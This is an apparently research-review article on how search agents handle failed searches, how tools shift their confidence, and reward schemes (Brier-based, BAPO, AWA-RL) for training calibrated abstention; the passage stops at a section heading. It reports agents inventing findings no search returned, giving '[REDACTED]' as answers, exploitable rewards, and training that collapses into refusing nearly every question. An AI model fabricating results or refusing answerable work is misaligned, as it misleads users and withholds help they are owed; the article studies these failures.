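Search-R1 is a small Qwen model that other researchers had trained to search, rewarding it only for matching the reference answer. It had little stored knowledge to use instead of search results, but its training had never rewarded it for replying "unknown". When searches returned failure messages, it searched more and then answered. In 72% of its wrong attempts, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four failure messages in a row, it wrote that it had found out who Laertes's father was.

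Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory and were often right. After the failure message, Opus 5.5 answered about 45% of the questions correctly and 47% incorrectly. Chandradevan and colleagues treat abstaining as the desired behaviour, but an answer from memory that is right about half the time scores roughly the same as abstaining at c = 1, and much worse at c = 3. The grading required an exact match with the expected words, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong.

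The system prompt made Opus 5.5 abstain more, but mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. On Natural Questions, its correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers only fell from 52.9% to 50.6%. The prompt instructed the model to abstain when it had no supporting evidence, so it withheld answers it could have given correctly from memory but could not find evidence for. Sonnet 5.5 did better. Across the two question sets, its correct answers fell by about 3 points and its wrong answers by about 6. A developer who only wants answers backed by documents might accept the loss of correct answers.

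Other tools return information that no model could have memorised. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for invented records, such as the balance of a bank account, and made every tool call fail. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", the model did so 45% of the time, often by giving "[REDACTED]" as the answer.

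One added sentence, which required the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before it replied, reduced such replies from 14.1% to 0.9% across all types of failure. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the result does not show whether the sentence also makes a model report failure when the data are good.

### Detecting that a search has failed

A database can report an error when a connection breaks, but a search engine has to estimate whether its results answer the question. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors that could trigger the failure message:

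- A small statistical model used only the search engine's match scores, such as the gap between the best result and the rest.
- A reranker, a language model that scores how well a passage fits a query, triggered the message if even the best passage scored too low.
- Qwen3-8B judged whether each passage could support an answer. The tool dropped the passages it rejected and reported failure if none remained.

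The researchers set the thresholds of the first two so that about 5% of answerable questions would trigger the message by mistake. They also tried the reranker at 10%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions. The second and third columns count questions on which the tool reported failure at least once.

| Detector | Failure reported, answer missing | Failure reported, answer present | Abstained, answer missing | Correct, answer present |
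|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15% | 31.5% |
| Match scores | 16% | 5% | 26% | 31.1% |
| Reranker, 5% setting | 26% | 4% | 29% | 31.5% |
| Reranker, 10% setting | 46% | 8% | 45% | 30.7% |
| Model as judge | 61% | 28% | 54% | 30.4% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 91% | 31.5% |

Abstention rose roughly in line with the share of missing answers the detector caught. If a model follows the message, a developer can therefore use the share a new detector catches to estimate how much it would help.

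The false alarms did little harm in this table, even with the model as judge. Qwen3-8B answered fewer than a third of these questions correctly, so most false alarms probably affected questions it would have got wrong. A stronger model has more correct answers to lose. On HotpotQA, the judge raised Haiku 4.5's abstention from 40.7% to 57.3% when the answer was missing, but lowered its accuracy from 54.0% to 45.3% when the answer was present. If an added abstention and a lost correct answer count equally, the judge is worth using only when more than about a third of the questions have no answer in the collection.

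### Recognising useless results without acting on them

The agent reads the results too, so it could serve as the detector. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only paragraphs about unrelated questions. After each search, the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the agent whether the result was useful. When the tool had failed, every model whose judgements they recorded called 97–100% of the results useless.

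Most of the agents kept searching even after judging five results in a row useless. At that point, five of the seven agents tested each stopped to answer at most 7% of the questions. Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer all 284, it got 114 right.

These results were easier to judge than the close matches from a real search engine, so the agents would probably be less accurate in practice. But the experiment measured recognising a failed search separately from acting on it, and the agents were much worse at acting on it. Explaining the problem to them had limited success. When the prompt told four open models to answer after five useless results in a row, two partly followed the rule and two ignored it. Three of the models also saw a running count of their own judgements, but still did not use it to decide when to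 stop.

Zhang and colleagues then had the surrounding software apply the rule. After the agent had judged five results useless, the software removed the search tool and left only the option to answer. When the tool had failed permanently, this raised every model's success rate. Across all the failure patterns they tested, Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

The test gave no credit for "I don't know", so success meant answering from memory. Only 114 of Haiku 4.5's 284 answers were correct, a precision of 40%, which is below break-even at c = 1. With that penalty for wrong answers, the software should still stop the search after five useless results, but the agent should then abstain unless it has good reason to trust its memory.

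## January 2026: search raises confidence in wrong answers and running code lowers it

An agent deciding whether to answer after a failed search can only go by its own confidence, which the search may have changed.

In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) had GPT and Llama models answer questions about obscure people and things. The models chose tools step by step and stated their confidence in each choice. They tended to give the same figure each time they used a particular tool, such as 80% for every search, so the figures didn't help distinguish good searches from bad ones. The figures were also usually too high. On one question set, more than 90% of them fell in ranges where confidence exceeded accuracy.

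A low calibration error can be misleading. On another of the study's question sets, GPT-3.5 refused most questions and got only 6% right. The researchers recorded confidence as zero when they could find none stated, so the model's expected calibration error was 0.01, which is nearly perfect.

*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), which tests models on hard questions about the Chinese web, found that search raised the calibration error of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 59% to 65%. It notes the same trend in BrowseComp (2025), OpenAI's English-language benchmark. Both tested only search, so they do not show whether other tools have the same effect.

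### Confidence in answers that stay wrong

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared search with running code in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, released in January and published at the ACL conference in July. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a search engine as the tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. The model either answered directly, used the tool because the prompt told it to, or used the tool after reinforcement learning had taught it how.

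The researchers then averaged the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers to the questions it missed in all three set-ups. The table shows these averages, with accuracy on the whole question set in brackets. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 contains easier problems.

| Questions | Tool | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
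| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% (15.5%) | 90.1% (34.3%) | 94.8% (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% (18.7%) | 91.1% (22.4%) | 96.7% (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% (12.2%) | 91.5% (4.4%) | 86.8% (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% (15.7%) | 90.4% (5.8%) | 87.9% (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% (63.4%) | 91.3% (48.6%) | 89.0% (77.0%) |

Search made the model more confident in answers that were still wrong, and running code made it less confident in them. Both differences between direct answers and trained tool use were statistically significant.

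Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the model can see that something went wrong. A search engine rarely gives such a warning, and the pages it returns often share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may also become more confident just because it has searched.

### Tool or task

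The experiment did not test both tools on the same questions, so the difference could come from the tasks. With prompted tool use, the model's confidence was between 90% and 92% on all five question sets. When it answered directly, its confidence had been below that range on factual questions and above it on mathematics. Prompting a model to act as an agent may therefore produce a confidence of about 91% whatever the tool.

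After reinforcement learning, confidence differed between the search and code agents, but they were also trained with different methods. Prompting the model to use code reduced accuracy on all three mathematics sets. On MATH-500, confidence in wrong answers fell by 6 points but accuracy fell by 15, so the model probably became more overconfident overall.

On Natural Questions, search may have done the reverse, improving calibration overall while making the remaining errors harder to spot. If the model's average confidence in all its direct answers was about 88%, it exceeded accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent's expected calibration error was 0.528, or about 53 points. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 67 points without search and 70 with it.

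Task difficulty also affects calibration. The trained code agent used the same interpreter on both benchmarks, but its calibration error was 0.151 on MATH-500 and 0.692 on the harder AIME 2024.

A fairer test would change the tools but keep the same questions. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) came close to this by testing Claude Opus 5 on 53 factual questions that the model could not answer from memory. With search alone, its average confidence was 45.5% and its accuracy was 32.5%. When it could also open pages, run code and make more tool calls, its confidence was 91.3% and its accuracy was 97.6%. Search alone therefore left the model only moderately overconfident, and the additional tools raised its confidence along with its accuracy.

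When the prompt included a plausible wrong answer attributed to another AI system, confidence rose to 69.2% when the model had only search, but accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that confidence depends partly on whether the model has seen something that looks like an answer. The result fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that irrelevant passages worsened calibration and a relevant one improved it.

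Liu treats these results as exploratory because the model often made more tool calls than its instructions allowed. The experiment did not separate the effect of running code from that of opening pages. Liu also chose questions that the model could solve with all its tools, which largely explains the high accuracy in that condition.

Models can also place too much trust in a code interpreter's output. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models. The models repeated plausible but false search results 68.0% of the time and moderately altered code output 35.5% of the time. Even on arithmetic problems they could solve unaided, they accepted the altered output in a third of cases. Six of the models accepted altered numbers about 40% of the time when the tool returned them, but only 2% of the time when the user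 supplied them.

These figures measure whether models repeated an error, not how confident they were. Real interpreters also rarely get arithmetic wrong. But if a program solves the wrong problem, an interpreter will still run it correctly, without an error message.

### Larger models

Later studies of larger models had mixed results, and they measured overall calibration or forecasting accuracy rather than confidence in answers that stay wrong. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, estimated the probabilities of 287 events, and retrieval improved every model's Brier score. In *TimeSeek* (2026), another forecasting test, search helped with economic and sports questions but was often neutral or harmful in politics, science and technology.

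An agent's confidence can fall as it takes more steps. On the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end. They were still far too confident, since they succeeded only 31% of the time.

Overconfidence also varies between models of similar strength. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a tool.

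### Rewarding accurate confidence

An agent trained only to answer correctly has no reason to state its confidence accurately. Xuan and colleagues therefore had search agents state a confidence q with each answer and included it in the reward. One version subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages:

reward = y − λ(q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the weight on calibration. Damani and colleagues at MIT had proposed this reward in 2025 with λ = 1.

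*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs a limit. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would score, on average, 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19. It could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The squared penalty never exceeds λ. With λ = 1, the honest model scores 0.25 on average, so it has no reason to do this.

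Another weakness of the full-weight reward (λ = 1) is that a model gains nothing by being right if it states zero confidence. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², where q is the stated confidence, so both score 0 when q = 0.

The reward also gives little encouragement on hard questions. If the model has a chance p of being right and honestly states q = p, its average reward is

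p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p².

Raising p from 5% to 10% then adds only 0.0075 to the reward. With λ = 1/3, it adds about 0.036.

To keep right answers ahead of wrong ones, Xuan and colleagues designed the margin-separated calibration reward:

- a right answer scores 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- a wrong answer scores −β₂q²

Both weights, β₁ and β₂, are positive. A right answer now scores at least 1, even with zero confidence, and a wrong one never scores above 0.

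This reward does not always encourage honesty, however. The average reward for stating q is

p[1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)] − (1 − p)β₂q².

Its slope with respect to q is 2pβ₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)β₂q. Setting this to zero gives the most profitable confidence:

**q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).**

For p between 0 and 1, this equals p only if β₁ = β₂. A model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67% confidence if β₁ is twice β₂, and 33% if β₂ is twice β₁.

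With equal weights β, the new reward is the weighted Brier reward in another form. Both cases combine into

(1 + β)y − β(q − y)²,

which is 1 + β times the earlier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). The table shows this for β = 1/2, which corresponds to λ = 1/3.

| Reward | Right, q = 0 | Right, q = 1 | Wrong, q = 0 | Wrong, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
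| Margin-separated, β₁ = β₂ = 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every entry in the last row is 1.5 times the one above it, so the two rewards favour the same behaviour. Reducing the weight on the Brier term is therefore enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Results of the training

The agents trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows their accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training.

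| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | ECE | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | ECE | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 33.1% | 0.036 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 40.5% | 0.177 | 40.1% | 0.127 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

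The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by about two-thirds with almost no change in accuracy. On Natural Questions, it cut the error by 34–43%. The full-weight Brier reward gave the lowest calibration error on SimpleQA-verified but lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. MASH, which penalises unneeded searches, hardly improved calibration on these questions and worsened it for two of the three models.

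Xuan and colleagues then replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web search. The agents trained with the margin-separated reward remained better calibrated than those trained only for correct answers, and their accuracy stayed within a point of the others'. Better search also improves calibration by making more answers correct. The smallest model got 35% right with the old Wikipedia and 76% with the live web. An agent that always stated 95% confidence would therefore be overconfident by about 60 points in the first case and 19 in the second.

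The reward also lowered the calibration error of the agent that ran code, from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025. On the AIME problems, the agent was still far more overconfident than the search agents.

An independent comparison did not confirm that the margin-separated reward is better. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each reward and averaged the results over eight question sets.

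| Model | Correct answers only: accuracy | Brier, λ = 1: accuracy | ECE | Margin-separated: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.188 | 33.5% | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.6% | 36.8% | 0.134 | 33.8% | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0% | 32.6% | 0.186 | 35.9% | 0.300 |

On the two 7B models, the full-weight reward preserved accuracy, while the margin-separated reward lowered it by about 3 points. Only Qwen3-4B lost accuracy with the full-weight reward, as in the original study. Both rewards improved calibration on every model, so the calibration benefit looks more reliable than the ranking of the two rewards.

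*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also found that calibration training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In one test, the training cut a single search agent's Brier score from 0.428 to 0.212, while accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.0%.

### From confidence to abstention

If an agent's confidence is accurate, the surrounding software can show its answer when q is above the break-even probability and otherwise reply "I don't know". An operator could set that threshold at 50% for a quiz and 90% for medical questions without retraining the agent.

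A low calibration error does not guarantee that a confidence threshold will be useful. Xu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidences with a single number. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's average calibration error from 0.518 to 0.151, lower than either reward achieved. But the Brier score was close to 0.25 on nearly every question set, the score a model would get by always stating 50%. If a model's confidences are all near 50%, a threshold will accept almost every answer or almost none.

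Training with the margin-separated reward seems to cause the opposite problem. If every confidence is either 0% or 100%, the calibration error and the Brier score are equal, because both give the share of answers whose confidence was wrong. The two scores are almost identical for this reward in most of the results from Xuan and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, so the agents were probably stating confidences near 0% or 100% most of the time.

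On that assumption, the published scores show what would happen if software withheld every answer with near-zero confidence. The table gives estimates for Qwen2.5-3B on 100 questions from SimpleQA-verified.

| Reward | Shown, right | Shown, wrong | Withheld, right | Withheld, wrong | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, λ = 1 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 76 | 18 | −3 |
| Margin-separated | 22 | 4 | 15 | 59 | 17 | −16 |

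The full-weight reward looks much better here than it did on accuracy alone. It had reduced the agent's right answers by about 15, but the margin-separated agent gave about that many right answers with no confidence, and the software would withhold those. For the 7B model, however, the full-weight reward loses useful answers. By the same estimate, the software would show 23 right answers, compared with about 33 under the margin-separated reward.

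At c = 1, either version scores far higher than showing every answer, which would score −27 for the margin-separated agent. At c = 9, both score below zero, and raising the threshold to 90% does not help because the wrong answers also have confidences near 100%. An operator can usefully reset the threshold only if the agent gives intermediate confidences that track its accuracy.

The reward that Xu and colleagues propose does not directly encourage such figures either. It rewards an agent in proportion to its confidence when it is right and penalizes it in proportion when it is wrong, with confidence limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the confidence, the average reward is (2p − 1)q. The agent therefore does best by stating at least 0.9 when p is above 50% and at most 0.1 when it is below. Its confidence can then show whether an answer passes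 a 50% threshold, but not a 90% one. In practice, agents trained with this reward ranked their answers better than those trained only for correctness, which reduced errors by 13.5% on average across different shares of questions answered.

Badly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful if answers with higher scores are right more often. In *BrowseConf* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30% of hard browsing questions correctly. Answers it gave with 90–94% confidence were right only 53% of the time, so an operator who took those scores literally at c = 3 would lose points. But answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average.

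An operator can correct for this by testing the agent on questions with known answers and recording its accuracy at each level of confidence. The operator then applies the threshold to the measured accuracy. Shen and colleagues gave such a table to a second model, which revised the agent's stated confidences. These revisions, together with advice on when to use each tool, lowered the average calibration error from 0.264 to 0.207.

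Such a table is valid only for the tools and kinds of question used in the test. When Xuan and colleagues moved their smallest margin-separated agent from the old Wikipedia to the live web, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 37% to 76%. With a table made before the change, the software would withhold many answers that had become reliable.

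## 2026: rewarding search agents for admitting they do not know

Developers usually train search agents with an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Training therefore favours even a wild guess over abstaining.

Liu and colleagues, who published the training method BAPO in January 2026, measured this effect on 80 questions that each require several facts. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a search agent that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. They prompted both models to reply "I DON'T KNOW" if they could not solve a question. Accuracy rose from 41.25% for Qwen to 51.25% for ReSearch, while abstentions fell from 18.75% to 3.65%.

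With only 80 questions, the published percentages can be converted to counts. Right answers rose from 33 to 41, wrong answers rose from 32 to 36, and abstentions fell from 15 to 3. (Three out of 80 is 3.75%, so the published 3.65% is probably an error.) On balance, training replaced 12 abstentions with 8 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which is an improvement unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than twice the reward for a right one.

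Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran a larger test in *EchoSpec*. They took questions whose answers were in Wikipedia and removed the passages that gave the answer from the searchable copy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 47% of these questions before training, and on 3–14%, depending on the run, after at most 100 steps of training with an outcome reward. But even before training, its abstentions depended only weakly on whether the answer was missing. Every model they tested abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often when the answer was missing than when it was there.

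### How BAPO rewards abstaining

Liu and colleagues tried rewarding Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more for abstaining than for answering wrongly. They gave 0.5 for "I don't know" whenever none of the rollouts for a question was right. The model began abstaining on hard questions instead of learning to solve them, and its accuracy improved less than with the outcome reward.

BAPO, short for boundary-aware policy optimisation, keeps this reward but withholds it at certain times:

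1. The agent makes eight attempts at a question, each with up to three searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
2. Each attempt earns between 0 and 1 according to how well its answer matches the reference answer, or −1 if the output has the wrong format.
3. If none of the eight attempts is right, each abstention among them earns 0.5. If any attempt is right, abstaining earns nothing.
4. Early in training, the software switches the 0.5 off unless abstentions fall below 5% of replies.
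5. When accuracy on separate questions has stopped improving for five steps, the software switches the 0.5 on. If a group then contains neither a right answer nor an abstention, the agent tries the question again, up to two more times.
6. Even at this stage, abstaining earns nothing if the eight attempts produced four or more different answers.

The third step replaces the labels used in earlier refusal training, and it tests whether the model can answer when it has the search engine. Taken literally, the published formula would rarely give a reward, because it scores answers by shared characters and a wrong answer nearly always shares some with the right one. The paper also describes the condition in words, requiring that none of the attempts be correct, and the calculations below use that version.

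The 5% floor in the fourth step keeps the model abstaining during training. When Liu and colleagues removed the floor, the 3B model stopped abstaining early in training and never started again, because no rollout contained an abstention to reward. Raising the floor to 20% made the model abstain on 30% of questions and lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 39.2%.

The sixth step is harder to justify because varied answers are a common sign of ignorance, and R-Tuning-U used them that way. Liu and colleagues treat them as a sign that the agent is still exploring, which they don't want to discourage. BAPO therefore teaches abstention mainly on questions where the agent keeps giving the same wrong answer, and less on those where it is plainly guessing.

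In one published example of the intended change, agents had to find where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born, but their searches returned only pages about other films and people. A 14B agent trained for correct answers noted that the film was missing, searched again, then named Ralph Pappier as the director without evidence and answered "Shanghai, China". The BAPO agent listed the similar films it had found and replied that it didn't know.

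### What BAPO achieved

The table compares two agents that Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 5,000 questions. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Test questions | Correct answers only: right | Wrong | BAPO: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 12.9% | 29.1% |
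| MuSiQue | 29.5% | 70.5% | 29.5% | 24.0% | 46.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5% | 40.5% | 57.0% | 11.1% | 31.9% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 6.3% | 36.1% |

On average, BAPO removed about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost one right answer. Precision rose from 51.7% to 57.8%. The paper reports relative changes, an 11.8% gain in precision and a 2.2% loss in accuracy. The agent abstained most on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where it still got nearly half the questions wrong. With 57.8% precision, its score is above zero only when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below about 1.4.

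Fine-tuning on examples did much worse. Liu and colleagues trained the model on its own correct attempts and on abstentions for questions it never got right. The resulting agent abstained on about 60% of questions and answered only 22% correctly.

They also tested BAPO on the 3B model with parts of the method removed. The scores per 100 questions are again calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining, 3B model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, c = 1 |
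|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 0% | 54.9% | −10 |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% | 6 |
| BAPO, also paid when answers vary | 43.3% | 20.4% | 36.3% | 7 |
| The same, and paid from the start | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% | 11 |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 14 |

Liu and colleagues describe the last version as extremely over-conservative, and it had the lowest score on their composite measure of the four that reward abstaining. The scoring rule at c = 1 reverses that order. BAPO gave 14 more right answers than the last version and 22 more wrong ones, so only 39% of its extra attempts were right. Those attempts raise the score only if c is below about 0.64. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, a model that can answer fewer than half of its questions ought to abstain often.

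The fixed reward has a drawback that this score doesn't measure. An agent that abstains early in training gets less practice at searching, so it may never answer questions it could have learned to answer. The timing of BAPO's reward is meant to prevent this, and BAPO's agent gave nearly the same number of correct answers as the agent that never abstained.

Liu and colleagues checked BAPO's refusals by giving the declined questions to the agent trained only for correct answers. That agent failed on 76.7% of the questions the 7B BAPO agent declined and answered the other 23% or so correctly. The figures for the 3B and 14B models were nearly the same. The 23% probably overstates the needless refusals, because the researchers used the best of five attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five, and it would still be right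 to decline.

### Why a tiny reward can lead to constant refusal

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried fixed rewards on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for abstaining, the trained model abstained on 99.9% of questions. When they gave nothing for abstaining, the same training produced an agent that answered 49% of questions correctly. The first model therefore averaged about 0.05 per question, although it could have learned to answer well enough to average about 0.49.

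The training algorithm probably explains this. Both Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rollouts for one question with each other. Each rollout i gets an "advantage",

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely. Yang and colleagues proved what this does when a group of G rollouts contains k abstentions and no right answers. Every abstention gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and every wrong answer gets −√(k/(G − k)). The difference in reward between abstaining and answering wrongly has cancelled out, so 0.05 has the same effect as 0.9.

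In a group of 16 rollouts with 15 wrong answers and one abstention worth 0.05, the abstention's advantage is √15 ≈ 3.9. If one of the wrong answers had been right, and so worth 1, its advantage would also be about 3.9, and the abstention's would be −0.06. A group with no right answer therefore pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as the second group pushes it towards the right answer, and the second group hardly discourages abstaining.

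*KARL* (2026), a study of factual questions, found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have the most influence on how a model learns to abstain. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, it found the same collapse as Gul and colleagues.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues subtract the group's mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. With the division and a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers, the agent abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Without the division, the size of the penalty mattered again. Across separate runs, raising it from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with missing answers from 31% to 45% and reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 24.7% to 20.9%.

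Many developers also add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues left it out, but including it might not have prevented their model's collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses training runs that begin with a negative average reward, and concludes that this penalty allows collapse more easily than simplified versions of it suggest.

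Fixed rewards do not always cause collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) used the 1, 0 and −1 scheme with and without retrieved text, and found that abstention rose on some sets of questions and fell on others. Zhang and colleagues also avoided collapse when they first fine-tuned their model on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. With an abstention reward of 0.2, the refusal rate was 24% after this "cold start", compared with 92% without it. The cold start may have helped because a better starting model produces fewer groups with no right answer.

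### Mixing in refusals and unanswerable questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the training data while keeping the outcome reward the same. They mixed unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning and gave a reward of 1 for declining them. An agent trained from scratch refused 6% of the test questions when 10% of its training questions were unanswerable, and 52% when 30% were. An agent trained after the cold start refused only 2%, even with 30% unanswerable questions. Because the same mixture affected the two agents so differently, a developer could not choose the right proportion in advance.

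Putting refusals into the fine-tuning examples worked better than the paper's summary suggests. When 10% of the examples were refusals, the agent declined 11% of the test questions without any reinforcement learning. Its wrong answers fell from 47% to 37%, while its right answers fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. But the method gave little control over how often the agent refused, since tripling the share of refusals in the examples left the refusal rate at 11%.

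### AWA-RL: a reward based on past success

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, AWA-RL, pays more for abstaining on questions the agent finds hard. They first run an agent that never abstains on each training question and record how often it is right. If that share is p, abstaining on the question earns a base reward of

b = 1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. The formula treats any p below 0.05 as 0.05. A right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

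At γ = 1, abstaining on a question that the agent gets right half the time earns a reward of 0.5. At γ = 0.2, it earns only 0.13, and abstaining on even the hardest questions earns no more than 0.45. A lower γ therefore makes the agent less likely to abstain. Zhang and colleagues introduced this exponent because abstaining takes less work than a long search, which biases agents towards abstaining.

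The second part of the method corrects the reward according to how often the agent is refusing. The p^γ values for a batch of questions imply an expected refusal rate m, which is one minus their average. If the observed rate is o, abstaining earns

- b − (1 + b)(o − m)/(1 − m) when the agent refuses too often
- b + (1 − b)(m − o)/m when it refuses too seldom

Suppose m is 20% and abstaining on some question has a base reward of 0.24. If the agent abstains 40% of the time, the reward drops to −0.07, slightly worse than a wrong answer. If it abstains only 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.62. Abstaining earns −1 when the agent abstains in every rollout and 1 when it abstains in none. Zhang and colleagues smooth the observed rate over several steps so that one unusual batch does not change the reward much.

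This correction probably prevents collapse. AWA-RL still divides by the standard deviation, so in a group with no right answers only the sign of the abstention reward matters. The base reward is never negative, so without the correction such groups would always favour refusing.

### What AWA-RL achieved

The agents trained on questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows averages over test questions from those two sets and HotpotQA, for agents that had the cold start. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

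| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 12 | −76 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 22 | −33 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% | 28 | −11 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 29 | 3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 25 | −31 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27 | −15 |
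| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 30 | −2 |

Zhang and colleagues consider γ = 0.2 the best setting because it had the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. It raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529. The agent gave 16 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones per 100 questions, a better trade-off than any fixed reward produced.

An operator who cares more about mistakes would choose γ = 1, which scores highest at c = 1, or the fixed reward of 0.8, which scores highest at c = 3. At similar refusal rates, the two kinds of reward gave similar results. AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 gave about 1.5 more right answers and 1.7 more wrong ones than a fixed reward of 0.4. After a cold start, then, AWA-RL mainly offers a range of milder settings.

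AWA-RL's advantage is much clearer when training starts from scratch, where every positive fixed reward for abstaining that the researchers tried led to agents that refused at least 92% of questions. With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL produced an agent that refused 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly, compared with 49% answered correctly by the agent trained with no reward for abstaining.

The gains also differed between question sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the cold-started agent with γ = 0.2 declined 34% of questions, and its precision rose from 61% to 77%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 59% to 51%, a much larger drop than the average. On HotpotQA, it declined 10% and gave slightly more right answers than before.

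### The break-even probability behind each reward

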